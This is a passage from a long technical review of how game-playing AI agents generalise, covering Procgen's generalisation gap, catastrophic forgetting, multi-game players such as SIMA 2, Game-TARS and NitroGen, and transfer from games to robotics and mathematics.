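An agent with 100 levels could memorise them, because it played each one many thousands of times. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a post about the same experiment, estimates that the agent with an unlimited supply of levels saw about two million, each exactly once. Memorising routes would not have helped that agent, and it did best on new levels.

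The network design also mattered. After training on 4,000 CoinRun levels, agents with the three-layer design that DQN used solved 78% of new levels, compared with 96% for agents with IMPALA's design. Only the network differed between these agents. IMPALA's network may help explain why it held up better in HackAtari, though its training method also differed from the other agents' in that study.

The number of training levels an agent needs to play new levels equally well depends on the game. In random mazes where the player sees only the nearby squares, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones. They needed about 128,000 training mazes to do as well on new mazes as on the ones they had trained on.

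### Procgen: what closing the gap costs

OpenAI then extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 games that all generate their own levels. The quantity of interest is the *generalisation gap*:

gap = average score on training levels − average score on new levels

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with 200 million training steps for each set. Agents trained on small sets overfitted badly in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones.

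A larger set does not require more practice, because the same 200 million steps are divided among more levels. With 100 levels, the agent spends about two million steps on each, and with 10,000 levels it spends about 20,000. Each run took roughly 24 hours on a graphics processor, so testing one size of training set on all 16 games would take 384 processor-hours, or 1,536 for the four repetitions the researchers used. They thought the full experiment needed too much computing to repeat regularly and recommended a standard test with 500 levels, where most games still show a large gap. The levels take almost no effort to make because a program generates them, but building 10,000 by hand for a commercial game would not be feasible.

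In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, agents trained on more levels also scored better on the *training* levels. A larger set is harder to memorise, but some levels are easy, and the skills agents learn on them help with the difficult ones.

Cobbe and colleagues also imitated the usual Atari set-up by giving agents the same levels in the same order every time. The agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. But when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general. Atari scores can't reveal this problem because researchers test the agent on the same game it trained on.

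*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) found a weakness in the gap as a measure by comparing trained agents with random play on the same levels. In Heist, the player collects keys in a maze to reach a gem. An agent trained on 200 levels eventually scored 6.9 on those levels, where random play scored 3.5. On new levels, it did no better than random play, and longer training did not help. A small gap can also be misleading, since an agent that has learned nothing has no gap.

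An agent's score can even depend on how the program chooses actions from its output. These agents give each action a probability, and the program can either sample an action according to those probabilities or always take the most likely one. In Miner, a digging game, the same networks scored 5.9 on new levels with sampling and 0.6 when always taking the most likely action, while random play scored 1.2. Keshari trained the agents far less than Cobbe and colleagues did, so the low scores are weak evidence of what Procgen agents can achieve.

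### Narrow training or a limit of learning from pixels?

NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, a summary of a paper by the games researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues, presents the brittleness of trained agents as one reason to think that artificial general intelligence is far off. The obvious reply is that the agents had narrow training. Training on only one version of Breakout provides no evidence about which features of the screen will stay the same in another. People bring years of experience from outside the game, as Cannell pointed out.

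The CoinRun and Procgen experiments support this reply for new layouts. In those experiments, an ordinary network learned from pixels, without being given a list of objects or rules of cause and effect. After training on enough levels, it solved new ones as reliably as the ones it had trained on.

But new levels of a game share its rules, controls and goal. In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that success on held-out levels does not show that a policy would transfer to another game. Varied levels also help only with the features that vary. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward on all two million levels. An experimenter would have to move the coin to find out which one the agent had learned. Blüml and colleagues cite a 2022 study of this problem as evidence that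 generated levels do not prevent it.

HackAtari can't settle the question for changed rules either, because its agents trained only on the normal games. A better test would train agents on many altered versions of a game and then test them on versions they hadn't seen, including some with new rules. If the gap closed as it did in Procgen, narrow training would be the likely cause of failures under changed rules too. So far, there is good evidence for that explanation with new layouts but little with new rules.

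### Learning games one after another

Training on different games one after another raises another problem. Suppose a network learns Breakout and then trains only on Pong. The reward in Pong does not depend on how well the network can still play Breakout, so training can overwrite the weights it used for Breakout. The sudden loss of an old skill during new training is called *catastrophic forgetting*.

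*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) measured catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new tasks, on Atari games. The researchers picked ten games at random from those that DQN plays at human level or better. They trained one network on the games in turn, returning to each several times, and periodically tested it on all ten. Each game counted for at most 1 point, awarded for human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1, and the network never managed to play more than one of the games at a time.

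Their remedy, *elastic weight consolidation*, makes it costly to change weights that mattered for an earlier game. When the network moves from game A to game B, it minimises

error on B + Σ (λ/2) *F*<sub>i</sub> (θ<sub>i</sub> − θ*<sub>A,i</sub>)²

Here θ<sub>i</sub> is a weight, θ*<sub>A,i</sub> is its value at the end of training on A, and *F*<sub>i</sub> estimates how much performance on A depends on it. The number λ sets how important the old game is relative to the new one. If λ = 1, changing a weight with *F* = 10 by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the total, while the same change to a weight with *F* = 0.1 adds only 0.0125. Training on B therefore mostly changes weights that matter little for A.

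With this penalty, the network learned to play several of the games. It also had other help, including a separate replay memory and a few reserved weights for each game, and a component that identified the current game.

Ten years later, forgetting remains a problem. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists how to learn tasks in sequence among the major unsolved problems of machine learning, and says that nobody has quantified how forgetting in reinforcement learning depends on how similar the tasks are. Outside games, *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that elastic weight consolidation reduced forgetting but did not prevent it, and that adjusting its settings made little difference.

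An agent can get a low forgetting score because it learned little to begin with. *ARROW* (2026) describes a test on six Atari games in a row, from Enduro to Ms. Pac-Man, in which one comparison agent forgot little because it had never learned to play well.

Agents can retain earlier skills better by keeping old experience to train on. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned four simulated parking tasks in turn. Two types of agent lost their skill at earlier tasks after switching to a new one. A third, which had a replay memory as DQN does, kept its skill as long as enough old samples remained in the memory. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had objected to this approach because the memory has to grow with the number of tasks. They also noted that agents do not forget if training mixes data from all the games from the start,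 since the weights then have to suit every game at once.

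## Players trained on many games at once

Mixing games from the start of training prevents forgetting, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues noted. It could also help with new games, which would be more useful. A network trained on fifty games might learn what most of them have in common, such as that things thrown in the air come down, and start the fifty-first already knowing it.

Whether learning from pixels transfers depends on what counts as new. The CoinRun agents were tested on new levels of a game they had already trained on. A player can also get a new task in a familiar game, such as making an axe when training covered only swords. In a new game, the look, controls and rules may all change at once. Luo and colleagues add that one set of weights can play many games without transferring to any other. Showing transfer still requires a test on a game left out of training.

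### One network for the Atari games

The first networks trained on several Atari games at once often played each game worse than a network trained on that game alone. The games share the same weights, so every update is a compromise between them. If Pong's errors would raise a weight by 0.3 and Breakout's would lower it by 0.2, the weight rises by 0.1, which is too little for Pong and the wrong direction for Breakout.

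Differences in scoring between games make this worse. If the network's estimates are off by 100 points in one game and by 1 point in another, the squared errors are 10,000 and 1, so training goes almost entirely toward reducing the error in the first game. DQN limited every reward to between −1 and 1, which helps, but a game that gives rewards every second still affects training more than one that gives them every minute.

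One early remedy was to train a separate expert on each game and then train a single network to copy them all. Starting from Actor-Mimic, a 2015 system of this kind, sped up learning on some new games but not on others. In 2018, DeepMind automatically rescaled each game's rewards during training. A single network then reached a median score slightly above the human baseline on the 57 games, compared with about 60% of the baseline without rescaling. The network had trained on all 57 games, so the result showed progress in reducing interference between games but didn't test transfer to new ones.

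The multi-game decision transformer, which Google researchers presented in 2022, included such a test. It learns from recordings of other agents' play, both good and bad. It predicts the next action from the recent frames, the recent actions and a target score. During training, the target is the score the recorded player went on to earn. During play, the target is set high, so the network picks actions that went with high scores in the recordings. As Luo and colleagues point out, this method can only select behaviour that is already in the data. For example, a high target will not lead the network to the key in Montezuma's Revenge if no recorded player ever reached it.

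The researchers trained the network on 41 Atari games and held out five others. It needed fine-tuning to play those five, but with a small sample of recordings from each, it did better than a standard method that started from scratch. The trained weights were a useful starting point, as in Farebrother and colleagues' work on alternative game modes.

DeepMind's Gato, from the same year, trained on a much wider mixture of tasks. One network learned Atari, simulated robot control, image captioning and conversation from data that the researchers had converted into sequences of numbered tokens. Gato scored at least half as well as the expert on about 450 of the 604 control tasks it had trained on. When the researchers fine-tuned it on a few held-out tasks, pretraining helped with simulated control and navigation but gave no advantage on the one Atari game, Boxing. This may be because Atari games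 look very different from one another.

### Generated worlds: XLand and AdA

There are only a few hundred Atari games, so in 2021 DeepMind built XLand, which generates 3D worlds and games to play in them. The goal of a game might be to bring a purple cube next to a yellow ball, or to stay out of another player's sight. The agents learned by reinforcement learning on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. They then earned some reward on nearly all of the generated test games, and on some handwritten ones, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

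The goals and layouts of these games had not come up in training, but the agent's body, the physics and the format of the goal description stayed the same. Moving to one of these games is a bigger change than moving to a new CoinRun level, but a much smaller one than moving from Breakout to chess.

The successor, AdA (for "adaptive agent"), appeared in 2023 and had to discover some of the rules for itself. In one world, touching two objects together might turn them into a third object that the agent needs, but the agent isn't told this. AdA gets several short attempts at each task and keeps its memory when the world resets between them. On new tasks, its score rose from one attempt to the next within minutes, about as quickly as people's did, while its weights stayed fixed.

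AdA learned to adapt in context by training on a vast number of tasks with different hidden rules. But it trained and adapted only within one family of worlds, with one set of controls.

Another way to adapt a player without changing its weights is to give it examples. REGENT, a pretrained player, looks up similar moments in demonstrations of the new game and uses them to choose its action, so someone must have played the game already.

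### NitroGen: copying a thousand games

Commercial games have far more variety than XLand, but most give a learning program no reward signal. Researchers can instead use *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions. Gameplay video is plentiful online, but it shows only what happened on the screen, not which buttons the player pressed.

OpenAI had earlier worked with video of Minecraft, a game about digging, building and fighting in a world made of blocks. It trained a network on a small set of recordings with known key presses, then used it to guess the key presses in about 70,000 hours of other video. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) uses videos that need less guessing, because the players put a picture of their controller in a corner, with each button lighting up as they press it. At first, mainly players who race to finish games quickly did this.

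The researchers collected 71,000 hours of such video and recovered the actions in three steps. First, a program compared 25 frames from each video with about 300 pictures of common controllers to find where the controller was. A network then read the buttons and joystick positions from that part of the screen. It was trained on eight million artificial frames, made by pasting controller pictures with random button states onto game footage. In a test on six games with known inputs, it read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames, though it was less exact about the joysticks. Finally, the researchers removed stretches where the player did nothing most of the time, because a network trained on them learned to do nothing too. They also blanked out the controller on the screen, because the player network could otherwise have read the actions from it.

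The remaining 40,000 hours come from more than 1,000 games but are spread very unevenly. Fifteen games supply over 1,000 hours each, and action role-playing games make up about a third of the total.

NitroGen takes a single frame, with no instructions, and outputs the next 16 controller actions. It therefore has even less history to draw on than DQN and can't adapt in context. Magne and colleagues tried giving it more past frames and found no benefit.

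Without fine-tuning, the network completed a fair share of 30 tasks in ten commercial games, such as beating a boss or reaching a location. It did about as well in games that generate their levels as in games with fixed maps that it might have memorised, which is evidence of transfer to new levels. In a separate experiment on transfer to new games, the researchers left one game out of pretraining, then fine-tuned the network on a limited amount of play from that game. They compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same data with the same amount of computing.

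They did this for two games. In a dungeon game seen from above at an angle, pretraining raised the task completion rate by 10% on average. In a 3D action role-playing game it raised it by 25%. The advertised figure of "up to 52%" comes from the second game, after fine-tuning on 30 hours of play, and covers only combat tasks:

| Tasks in the held-out 3D game | Relative gain from pretraining |
|---|---|
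| Combat | 52% |
| Navigation | 25% |
| Tasks peculiar to that game | 5% |

These gains are relative, so if the network without pretraining won 25% of its fights, a 52% gain would bring it to 38%. Pretraining helped a lot with fighting and navigation, which are common to many games in the training data, but it barely helped with what made the game different from others.

### Game-TARS: one keyboard and mouse

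Sharing weights across games is harder if every game has its own list of actions. In Gato's training data, a joystick move in Atari and a motor command for a robot had nothing in common. *Game-TARS* (2025), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, describes a player with the same three basic actions in every game: move the mouse by some distance, click a button or press keys. The network starts as a *vision-language model*, a language model that also takes images as input. ByteDance trained it on more than 20,000 hours of play from over 500 games, along with image captions, questions about pictures, and records of software agents at work. Some of the human players thought aloud as they played, so the network could learn to reason in words before it acted.

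A player running forward holds down one key for seconds, so over 90% of recorded keyboard actions repeat the one before. A network trained to copy these recordings can match most actions by always repeating the last one, without learning when to switch. Game-TARS therefore halves an action's weight in training each time it repeats (1, ½, ¼ and so on). With ordinary training, the network predicted 59% of all actions correctly, but only 12% of those where the player switched to something new. With the halving, the figures were 47% and 39%. Despite the lower overall accuracy, success in Minecraft combat rose from 15% to 22%.

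To prepare its network for unfamiliar controls, ByteDance also swapped the keys at random in some recordings, so that X might mean "move forward", and stated the new meaning in the instructions. It also multiplied the mouse movements by a random factor, which the network could work out only from how far the view turned after its earlier moves. This is a small, deliberate version of the adaptation AdA learned. A NitroGen-style player, which sees only one frame, could not work out the factor.

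ByteDance tested Game-TARS on four unseen browser games: a race, a jumping game, an endless runner and a flying game. It compared the results with those of people who had never played them. Game-TARS scored higher than the people in the jumping and flying games and came close in most of the rest. The comparison somewhat favours Game-TARS, because the games paused while it computed its moves and its instructions included the basic rules and controls. Two of the scores also covered only 20 seconds of play, and each side counted only its best result, from at least five runs for Game-TARS and at least four people.

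In a research version of the shooting game Doom, Game-TARS beat three general-purpose models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on almost all of the four maps tested. It also navigated nearly every map tried in MiniWorld, a plain 3D simulator for navigation and handling objects. Both are whole games outside the training set, which makes them a stronger test than NitroGen's ten games, and Game-TARS was not fine-tuned on either. But its training on several hundred games, many of them shooters, had already covered most of what Doom requires.

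Game-TARS's best-known result is a success rate in Minecraft about twice that of earlier AI players. This was a test of new tasks in a familiar game rather than of an unfamiliar game. Game-TARS had seen a great deal of Minecraft in training, and ByteDance tested it on new tasks in new starting positions.

### SIMA and SIMA 2

DeepMind's SIMA follows instructions such as "go to the campfire" in 3D games, using the screen, keyboard and mouse. Google DeepMind (2024) compared it with specialist agents, each trained on only one game. With the specialists' performance set at 100%, SIMA scored about 165% when trained on all the games, and about 90% on a game left out of its training. Training on many games therefore helped SIMA, whereas the early Atari games had interfered with one another. These percentages don't measure how well the specialists themselves played.

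SIMA 2 replaces most of the old network with Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's language model Gemini. In *SIMA 2*, DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) first trained it to copy human play in ten environments, seven of them commercial games. In some sessions one person gave instructions while another played, so that the instructions caused the actions. A larger Gemini model added written reasoning and dialogue to a small set of examples. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check success, still only in the training games.

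In those games SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate and came close to experienced human players, though not in combat. DeepMind then tested both agents on two games that neither had trained on: ASKA, in which players build a Viking village, and Minecraft, using MineDojo's 50 types of task.

SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each game. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 managed only two of the 50 types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 managed 26 at least some of the time. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little beyond opening the map or picking up something right beside it, while SIMA 2 could find a campfire and choose the right buttons in unfamiliar menus.

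DeepMind also recruited people who played video games but did not know ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts, they succeeded at 32% of 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks. *SIMA 2* concludes that the agent's performance is approaching that of a person playing such a game for the first time, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the numbers. People tended to run out of time, while agents failed because they explored badly.

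DeepMind used the players' first attempts because, within two or three tasks, they had learned how the game worked and no longer counted as beginners. An average over their first hour would have been a harder target for SIMA 2, which has only a short memory of its own play.

SIMA 2 can improve in a new game by a slower method. In ASKA, one Gemini model proposes tasks, a second scores videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trains on the scored attempts. The agent eventually scored above 50, the threshold for success, on every task in a fixed set, and it outscored the human recordings on some. This training needs no human demonstrations, but it changes the agent's weights, and ASKA is no longer an unseen game afterward.

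Game training also weakened some of Gemini's other abilities. SIMA 2 scored 8% lower on programming, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on hard science questions than the same model before game training. The SIMA Team calls these reductions modest, and they are small compared with the losses in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari network, but the drop in science is still noticeable.

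Julian Togelius of NYU called the result interesting in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He thought earlier attempts to train one system to play several games had not succeeded, and that playing in real time from the screen alone is "hard mode". In *SIMA 2* (2025), its announcement of the agent, Google DeepMind reports that the agent still does poorly at long, multi-step tasks, remembering what happened earlier, and precise control.

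### Players from the second half of 2026

DeepMind was still putting forward SIMA 2 as its agent in August 2026. That month, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) announced research in EVE Online, a space game whose players have built up an economy and rival alliances over more than 20 years. The research begins in an offline copy of the game. Moufarek and Bolton chose the game because it requires memory, continual learning and plans that last weeks or months. These requirements overlap heavily with SIMA 2's weaknesses.

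Other groups have moved faster, mostly with smaller models and cheaper games. *Game2Player* (2026) has one AI agent turn web games into training environments while others try to play them, some by looking at the screen and some by writing programs. This produced 568 environments and 307 hours of play. *Player-1* (2026) learns first by imitating about 6,000 recordings, then by reinforcement learning in 16 artificial environments designed around kinds of control that many games share. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) trains one network to imitate hand-written expert programs for only two or three games, then tests it on a different game with no practice. Gamer trained on about 2,400 hours of play from several games, then went through instruction training and reinforcement learning centred on one of them, the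 role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail.

Luo and colleagues report these results:

| Player | What was new | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamer | Two side quests in a familiar game | Itself before the later training | 80% and 84% success, up from 34% and 48% |
| Player-1 | Minecraft tasks, outside its 16 practice environments | Strongest other model tested | 38% success against 13% |
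| Game2Player | A separate set of browser games | The same model without the new training | 53% progress, up from 30% |
| Distilled browser player | Two unseen browser games | Best other method | 26 and 24 successes in 30 runs, against at most 19 and 12 |

Gamer's very large gains were on new tasks in a game it had trained on extensively. The distilled player succeeded only on the first task in each new game. Every method failed the second task, which could not be completed within the test's limit of 100 steps. In progress through the tasks, the distilled player was well ahead in one game (39% against 24%) and slightly behind in the other (58% against 60%).

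*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) comes closest to DQN's original method. It used 395 small browser games, selected from 2,522 because their scores change often enough to serve as a reward. A model with about two billion weights first copied a larger model's play, then learned from the score by reinforcement learning, using the same weights for all the games. Its instructions were to discover the controls and make progress, with no explanation of any game. The final test is on other games, and the action continues while the model is computing.

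Models score lower when the game doesn't pause for them, and the drop can be large. On four sets of games, Gamer's eight-billion-parameter model, before its later training, averaged 33.9 points when the game paused for it and 29.5 when it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, fell from 52.1 to 17.6. NitroGen's tests and the browser tests of Game-TARS all paused the game.

### More games, or a language model?

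The current players have trained on many more games than the Atari networks did, and most of them began as language models. To separate the effects of these two differences, one would train four players: one with both the language model and the extra games, one with each alone, and one with neither. Nobody has published this experiment for a large player, but several partial comparisons exist.

Language pretraining alone does very little to prepare a model for this kind of play. *SIMA 2* reports that in the ten training environments, the ordinary Gemini Flash-Lite model succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger Pro model at 7.0%, even after considerable work on their instructions. Their pretraining covered what a campfire is, for example, but they could not reliably steer towards one.

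Training on gameplay alone, on the other hand, gave SIMA 1 little success in ASKA and Minecraft. It had a pretrained vision network, but it learned language from scratch, using only the words in its gameplay data. Gemini may not account for all of SIMA 2's lead on new games. SIMA 2 also had an extra training game, the added reasoning examples and a stage of reinforcement learning, and the SIMA Team did not test the effect of each separately on the held-out games.

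Some of what SIMA 2 did there is very hard to explain without Gemini. In The Gunk, an adventure game outside its training, the screen showed the words "absorb" and "hold", and the agent held down the mouse button to suck up the slime. It also follows instructions in French and German, although its gameplay training was only in English. SIMA 2 had never trained on playing Minecraft, but the internet is full of guides to the game, and Gemini's training data very probably included some of them. DeepMind included Minecraft partly to see whether that knowledge would help. ASKA is a cleaner test because it came out in 2024, so Gemini's training data probably contained less about it.

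DeepMind's 2024 control experiment shows that SIMA used its instructions. Without any language training or instructions, the agent scored just above 30% of the specialists' level, and it gathered resources when it should have been walking somewhere. A person who had not heard the instruction would fail too, so the experiment does not show how much a pretrained language model adds.

*Game-TARS* provides the best figures on the value of training on more games. A version with a limited range of training data succeeded at 42% of Minecraft tasks. Adding 200 billion tokens of data from other games raised this to 65%, and then adding non-game data (picture and video questions and the work of other software agents) raised it to 72%. All three versions started from a pretrained vision-language model, so the 42% already includes whatever that model contributed. The comparison also doesn't show whether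 the gains came from the variety of the added data or its quantity.

*Game-TARS* also compared play with and without reasoning in words, and the effect depended heavily on the game. In 2048, a puzzle about sliding and merging numbered tiles, the player scored 445 without reasoning and 986 when it reasoned before every move. In Doom, the same change cut its score from 13.2 to 7.2, partly because its reasoning led it to conclude wrongly that it had already reached its goal.

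NitroGen takes no language input, so it gives separate evidence that training on games helps. Watching other games improved its play on held-out games, mostly in combat and navigation. A much larger experiment from October 2026, described by Luo and colleagues, had similar results. Researchers trained players in 120 configurations, varying the amount of data, the number of different worlds and the size of the model. More data improved play in the training worlds, while more variety improved play in related worlds but helped only slightly in distant ones. Early in training, the players improved almost everywhere, apparently because they were learning to use the controls. Later, they improved only in the training worlds and similar ones.

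Variety seems to matter more than quantity when the player can practise in the new game. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) tests this with a world model, which predicts the next frame but does not play. Researchers trained the model on recordings of different games, then on 1,000 moments of human play from each new game. When the first stage used two recordings from each of 20 games, the model went on to predict 34.0% of new frames exactly. When it used all the recordings from only four games, a similar amount of data, the figure was 29.2%. Before training on the new games, no version got more than 3% right. The study was small, with five new games and one run of pretraining, but the pattern resembles the results on the held-out Atari games, where earlier training helped only once the network had learned something about the new game.

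It is plausible that playing many games teaches a network to steer, aim, open menus and keep its balance in a 3D world, while the language model supplies knowledge of what objects are for and what the words on the screen mean. A player could have both and still be unable to work out an unfamiliar rule. Luo and colleagues caution that a player can succeed in a held-out game by using navigation and object-handling skills that the training games also require. Much of ASKA, for example, will be familiar to someone who has played Valheim, another Viking survival game and one of SIMA 2's training games. A game in which wood sinks, fire heals and the map is upside down would better test whether the player can learn.

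## Whether skill moves between games and other work

People who saw the Atari agent as an early general intelligence expected its successors to apply what they learned from one game to other games and, eventually, to other work, such as booking a flight, moving a robot arm or solving a geometry problem. Researchers have tested whether practice at games helps with other work, and also whether learning from text makes a network better at control.

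### OpenAI's Universe

In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, software that let an agent use almost any computer program as a person does, by looking at the screen and working a virtual keyboard and mouse. In the announcement, *Universe* (2016), OpenAI described its goal as a single agent that could use past experience to master unfamiliar tasks quickly, which it said would be "a major step towards general intelligence". Jack Clark (2016), in *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI, took OpenAI's effort on Universe as a sign that AI developers were now competing more over environments and computing power than over fixed datasets.

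The release included the Atari games, 1,000 simple browser games written in Flash, and 80 small web tasks. The easiest web task was to click a particular button, and one of the hardest was to reply to a message in an imitation email program. OpenAI had also begun work on more realistic tasks. In one, the agent received the details of a flight and had to search for it on a copy of a booking site.

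Agents learned some of these tasks quite well. After an hour of training, one agent scored 17, on a scale from −21 to 21, in a version of Pong that ran at four times the normal speed. People scored −11. Reinforcement learning also worked on several racing games. But only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games came with a reward, because each game stored its score differently and OpenAI had to train a separate network to read the score off the screen. Reinforcement learning did poorly on some of the web tasks because the agent could not find the reward by exploring.

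An agent that starts by acting at random may almost never earn a reward. Universe's screen was 1,024 pixels wide and 768 high, so a random click hits a button of 100 by 30 pixels about once in 262 tries. If a task requires clicking three such buttons in order, and any wrong click ends the attempt, random clicking succeeds about once in 18 million attempts. Random typing is similarly unlikely to work, since five random letters spell "Paris" about once in 12 million tries. Every failed attempt earns zero, so the agent can't tell a near miss from a completely wrong attempt. DQN failed at Montezuma's Revenge for the same reason, whereas in Breakout even random play scores by breaking a brick or two.

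OpenAI found that behaviour cloning could solve the web tasks where exploration had failed. But the agent then gets its first successes from people who already know what a web page is for.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the web tasks, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the years the field, including OpenAI, had spent on reinforcement learning in games were "a misstep". He had always doubted that games would lead to something like an accountant, and had wanted an agent that did real work on a computer. But he thought the web agent also came "way too early". Rewards were so rare that an agent pressing keys at random would use enormous amounts of computing without ever starting to learn. In his view, the agent lacked the representations that a language model acquires in pretraining, which is why developers now build computer-using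 agents on top of language models.

A language model improves the odds in the button example. If it understands web pages well enough to choose the right button three times in ten, it completes all three steps in 2.7% of attempts, or about one in 37, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to reinforce.

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman considers Universe the right idea, perhaps a decade too early, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a profile that draws on an interview. The plan was to train one agent on a great many environments together, but the system was unwieldy and the models did not generalise.

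Karpathy and Schulman agree about the timing, but they describe different failures. Sparse reward explains why agents could not learn some of the tasks at all. It doesn't explain why agents that could learn games like Pong did not become general players after learning many of them. SIMA 2 and Game-TARS, which combine a pretrained language model with training on many games, look a lot like Universe with the language model it lacked. Their results favour Schulman's view that the idea was sound, but most of their successes are in games, and Karpathy's doubt was about tasks outside games.

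### From desktop games to robots

Robotics is a natural place to look for transfer from games, because robots also have to turn what they see into movements, and recordings of robots are expensive. *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) cites a robot dataset that took 50 people at 13 institutions a year to collect. For *D2E*, 14 people recorded a comparable amount of play in a month, 335 hours across 31 computer games.

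The researchers then trained a network to infer the key presses and mouse movements in other videos, as OpenAI had done for Minecraft. The network's input extends a tenth of a second past each action, so that the action's effect is visible. They used the network to label another 1,055 hours of play from YouTube.

They next trained a vision-language model with about a billion weights on the players' actions, and finally fine-tuned it on robot tasks. One version used 259 hours of the recorded play, and another also used the YouTube videos. The baseline was the same vision-language model, fine-tuned on the robot tasks without any game training. These are the percentages of successful attempts:

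| Test | No game training | Recorded play | Recorded play and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated robot arm) | 84.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 |
| Long tasks within LIBERO | 54.2 | 93.6 | 87.2 |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 19.9 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| CANVAS (simulated navigation) | 75.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 |
| Real arm putting a cube in a box | 70 | 80 | 80 |

The long tasks account for about five-sixths of the gain on LIBERO. On the other three groups of LIBERO tasks, the baseline already succeeded at least 93% of the time and had little room to improve. On Meta-World, game training similarly helped most on the hardest group, raising success from 8% to 20% or more, while success on the easy group fell slightly.

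Choi and colleagues' headline results, 96.6% on LIBERO and 83.3% on CANVAS, come from different models. Adding the YouTube videos improved navigation, mostly when the instructions were misleading, but hurt performance on LIBERO, which tests object handling. The researchers think that handling objects depends on precise human recordings, while navigation depends more on planning and benefits from variety. The network that guessed labels for the videos was imprecise, getting only 28% of key presses right in one 2D game it had not been trained on.

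The result on the real arm is much weaker evidence. Each model had 30 attempts, so the improvement from 70% to 80% is a difference of three cubes, which could easily be luck.

D2E is a case of weight transfer, since the robot training started from a network trained on games. The gain on long tasks is too large to dismiss. But the baseline had no extra training to match the hundreds of hours of play, so the comparison can't show that the extra data had to come from games. Recordings of people editing photographs or filling in spreadsheets also pair a changing screen with hand movements, and might have helped too.

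### From simple games to mathematics

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model with seven billion weights on two simple games and then tested it on mathematics, which looks much less like a game than moving a cube does. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board, and the model has to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it sees two pictures of an object and says whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and an answer in the right format earned another 0.1. The model practised on 36,000 examples of each game and saw no mathematics problems during this training.

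| Test (percentage correct) | Before | After both games |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 |
| Arithmetic about pictures of blocks | 54.9 | 81.7 |
| College-level questions in six disciplines | 45.7 | 47.7 |

Its average on general vision tests hardly changed, from 72.4 to 72.2. It improved very greatly on pictures of blocks but gained only about three points on mathematics in general.

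Xie and colleagues also report that their game-trained model beat MM-Eureka, a version of the same base model that other researchers had trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points on geometry. That margin is misleading because the geometry score averages two tests, and MM-Eureka got only 3.8% on one of them. A score that low from a model that is otherwise good at geometry suggests a problem with how it gave its answers. On the other test, MM-Eureka beat the game-trained model by 53.1% to 51.0%.

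The experiments with Snake alone are more informative, because the researchers changed one part of the training at a time. The scores are averages over the mathematics, geometry and block tests:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1 |
| Snake, full version | 62.3 |
| Random moves marked as correct | 49.4 |
| Copying the correct answers instead of reinforcement learning | 47.2 |
| Board described in words, without a picture | 59.6 |
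| No hints on how to reason | 59.5 |

Almost all of the gain disappeared when random moves were marked as correct. The model therefore had to learn something about good play, and extra practice at writing out its reasoning was not enough. Learning by copying from the same game data made the model much worse at mathematics and geometry.

Most of the gain did not depend on pixels. When the model received the positions of the snakes and apples as text, it still gained 10.5 of the 13.2 points, even though the tests themselves contained pictures.

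Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the hints, and some were mathematical. One was to find the nearest apple by its Manhattan distance, which is the number of squares across plus the number up or down. Snake raised the mathematics score from 47.7 to 49.4 with the hints, but only to 48.0 without them. So Snake on its own did very little for mathematics in general, though it still helped with geometry and the blocks.

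The same model also played seven Atari games that were not in its game training, and its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251. As with DQN's scores, adding up points from different games can be misleading. Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders accounted for about nine-tenths of the increase, while the Breakout score fell from 9 to 0 and the Pong score stayed the same.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three games without using pictures: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a version of poker with three cards. One model played both sides of each game, so its opponent improved as it did. The only reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

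Self-play can reward the wrong thing if one side has an advantage. The researchers therefore kept a running average, *b*, of the results for each role in each game, and trained on

advantage = result − *b*

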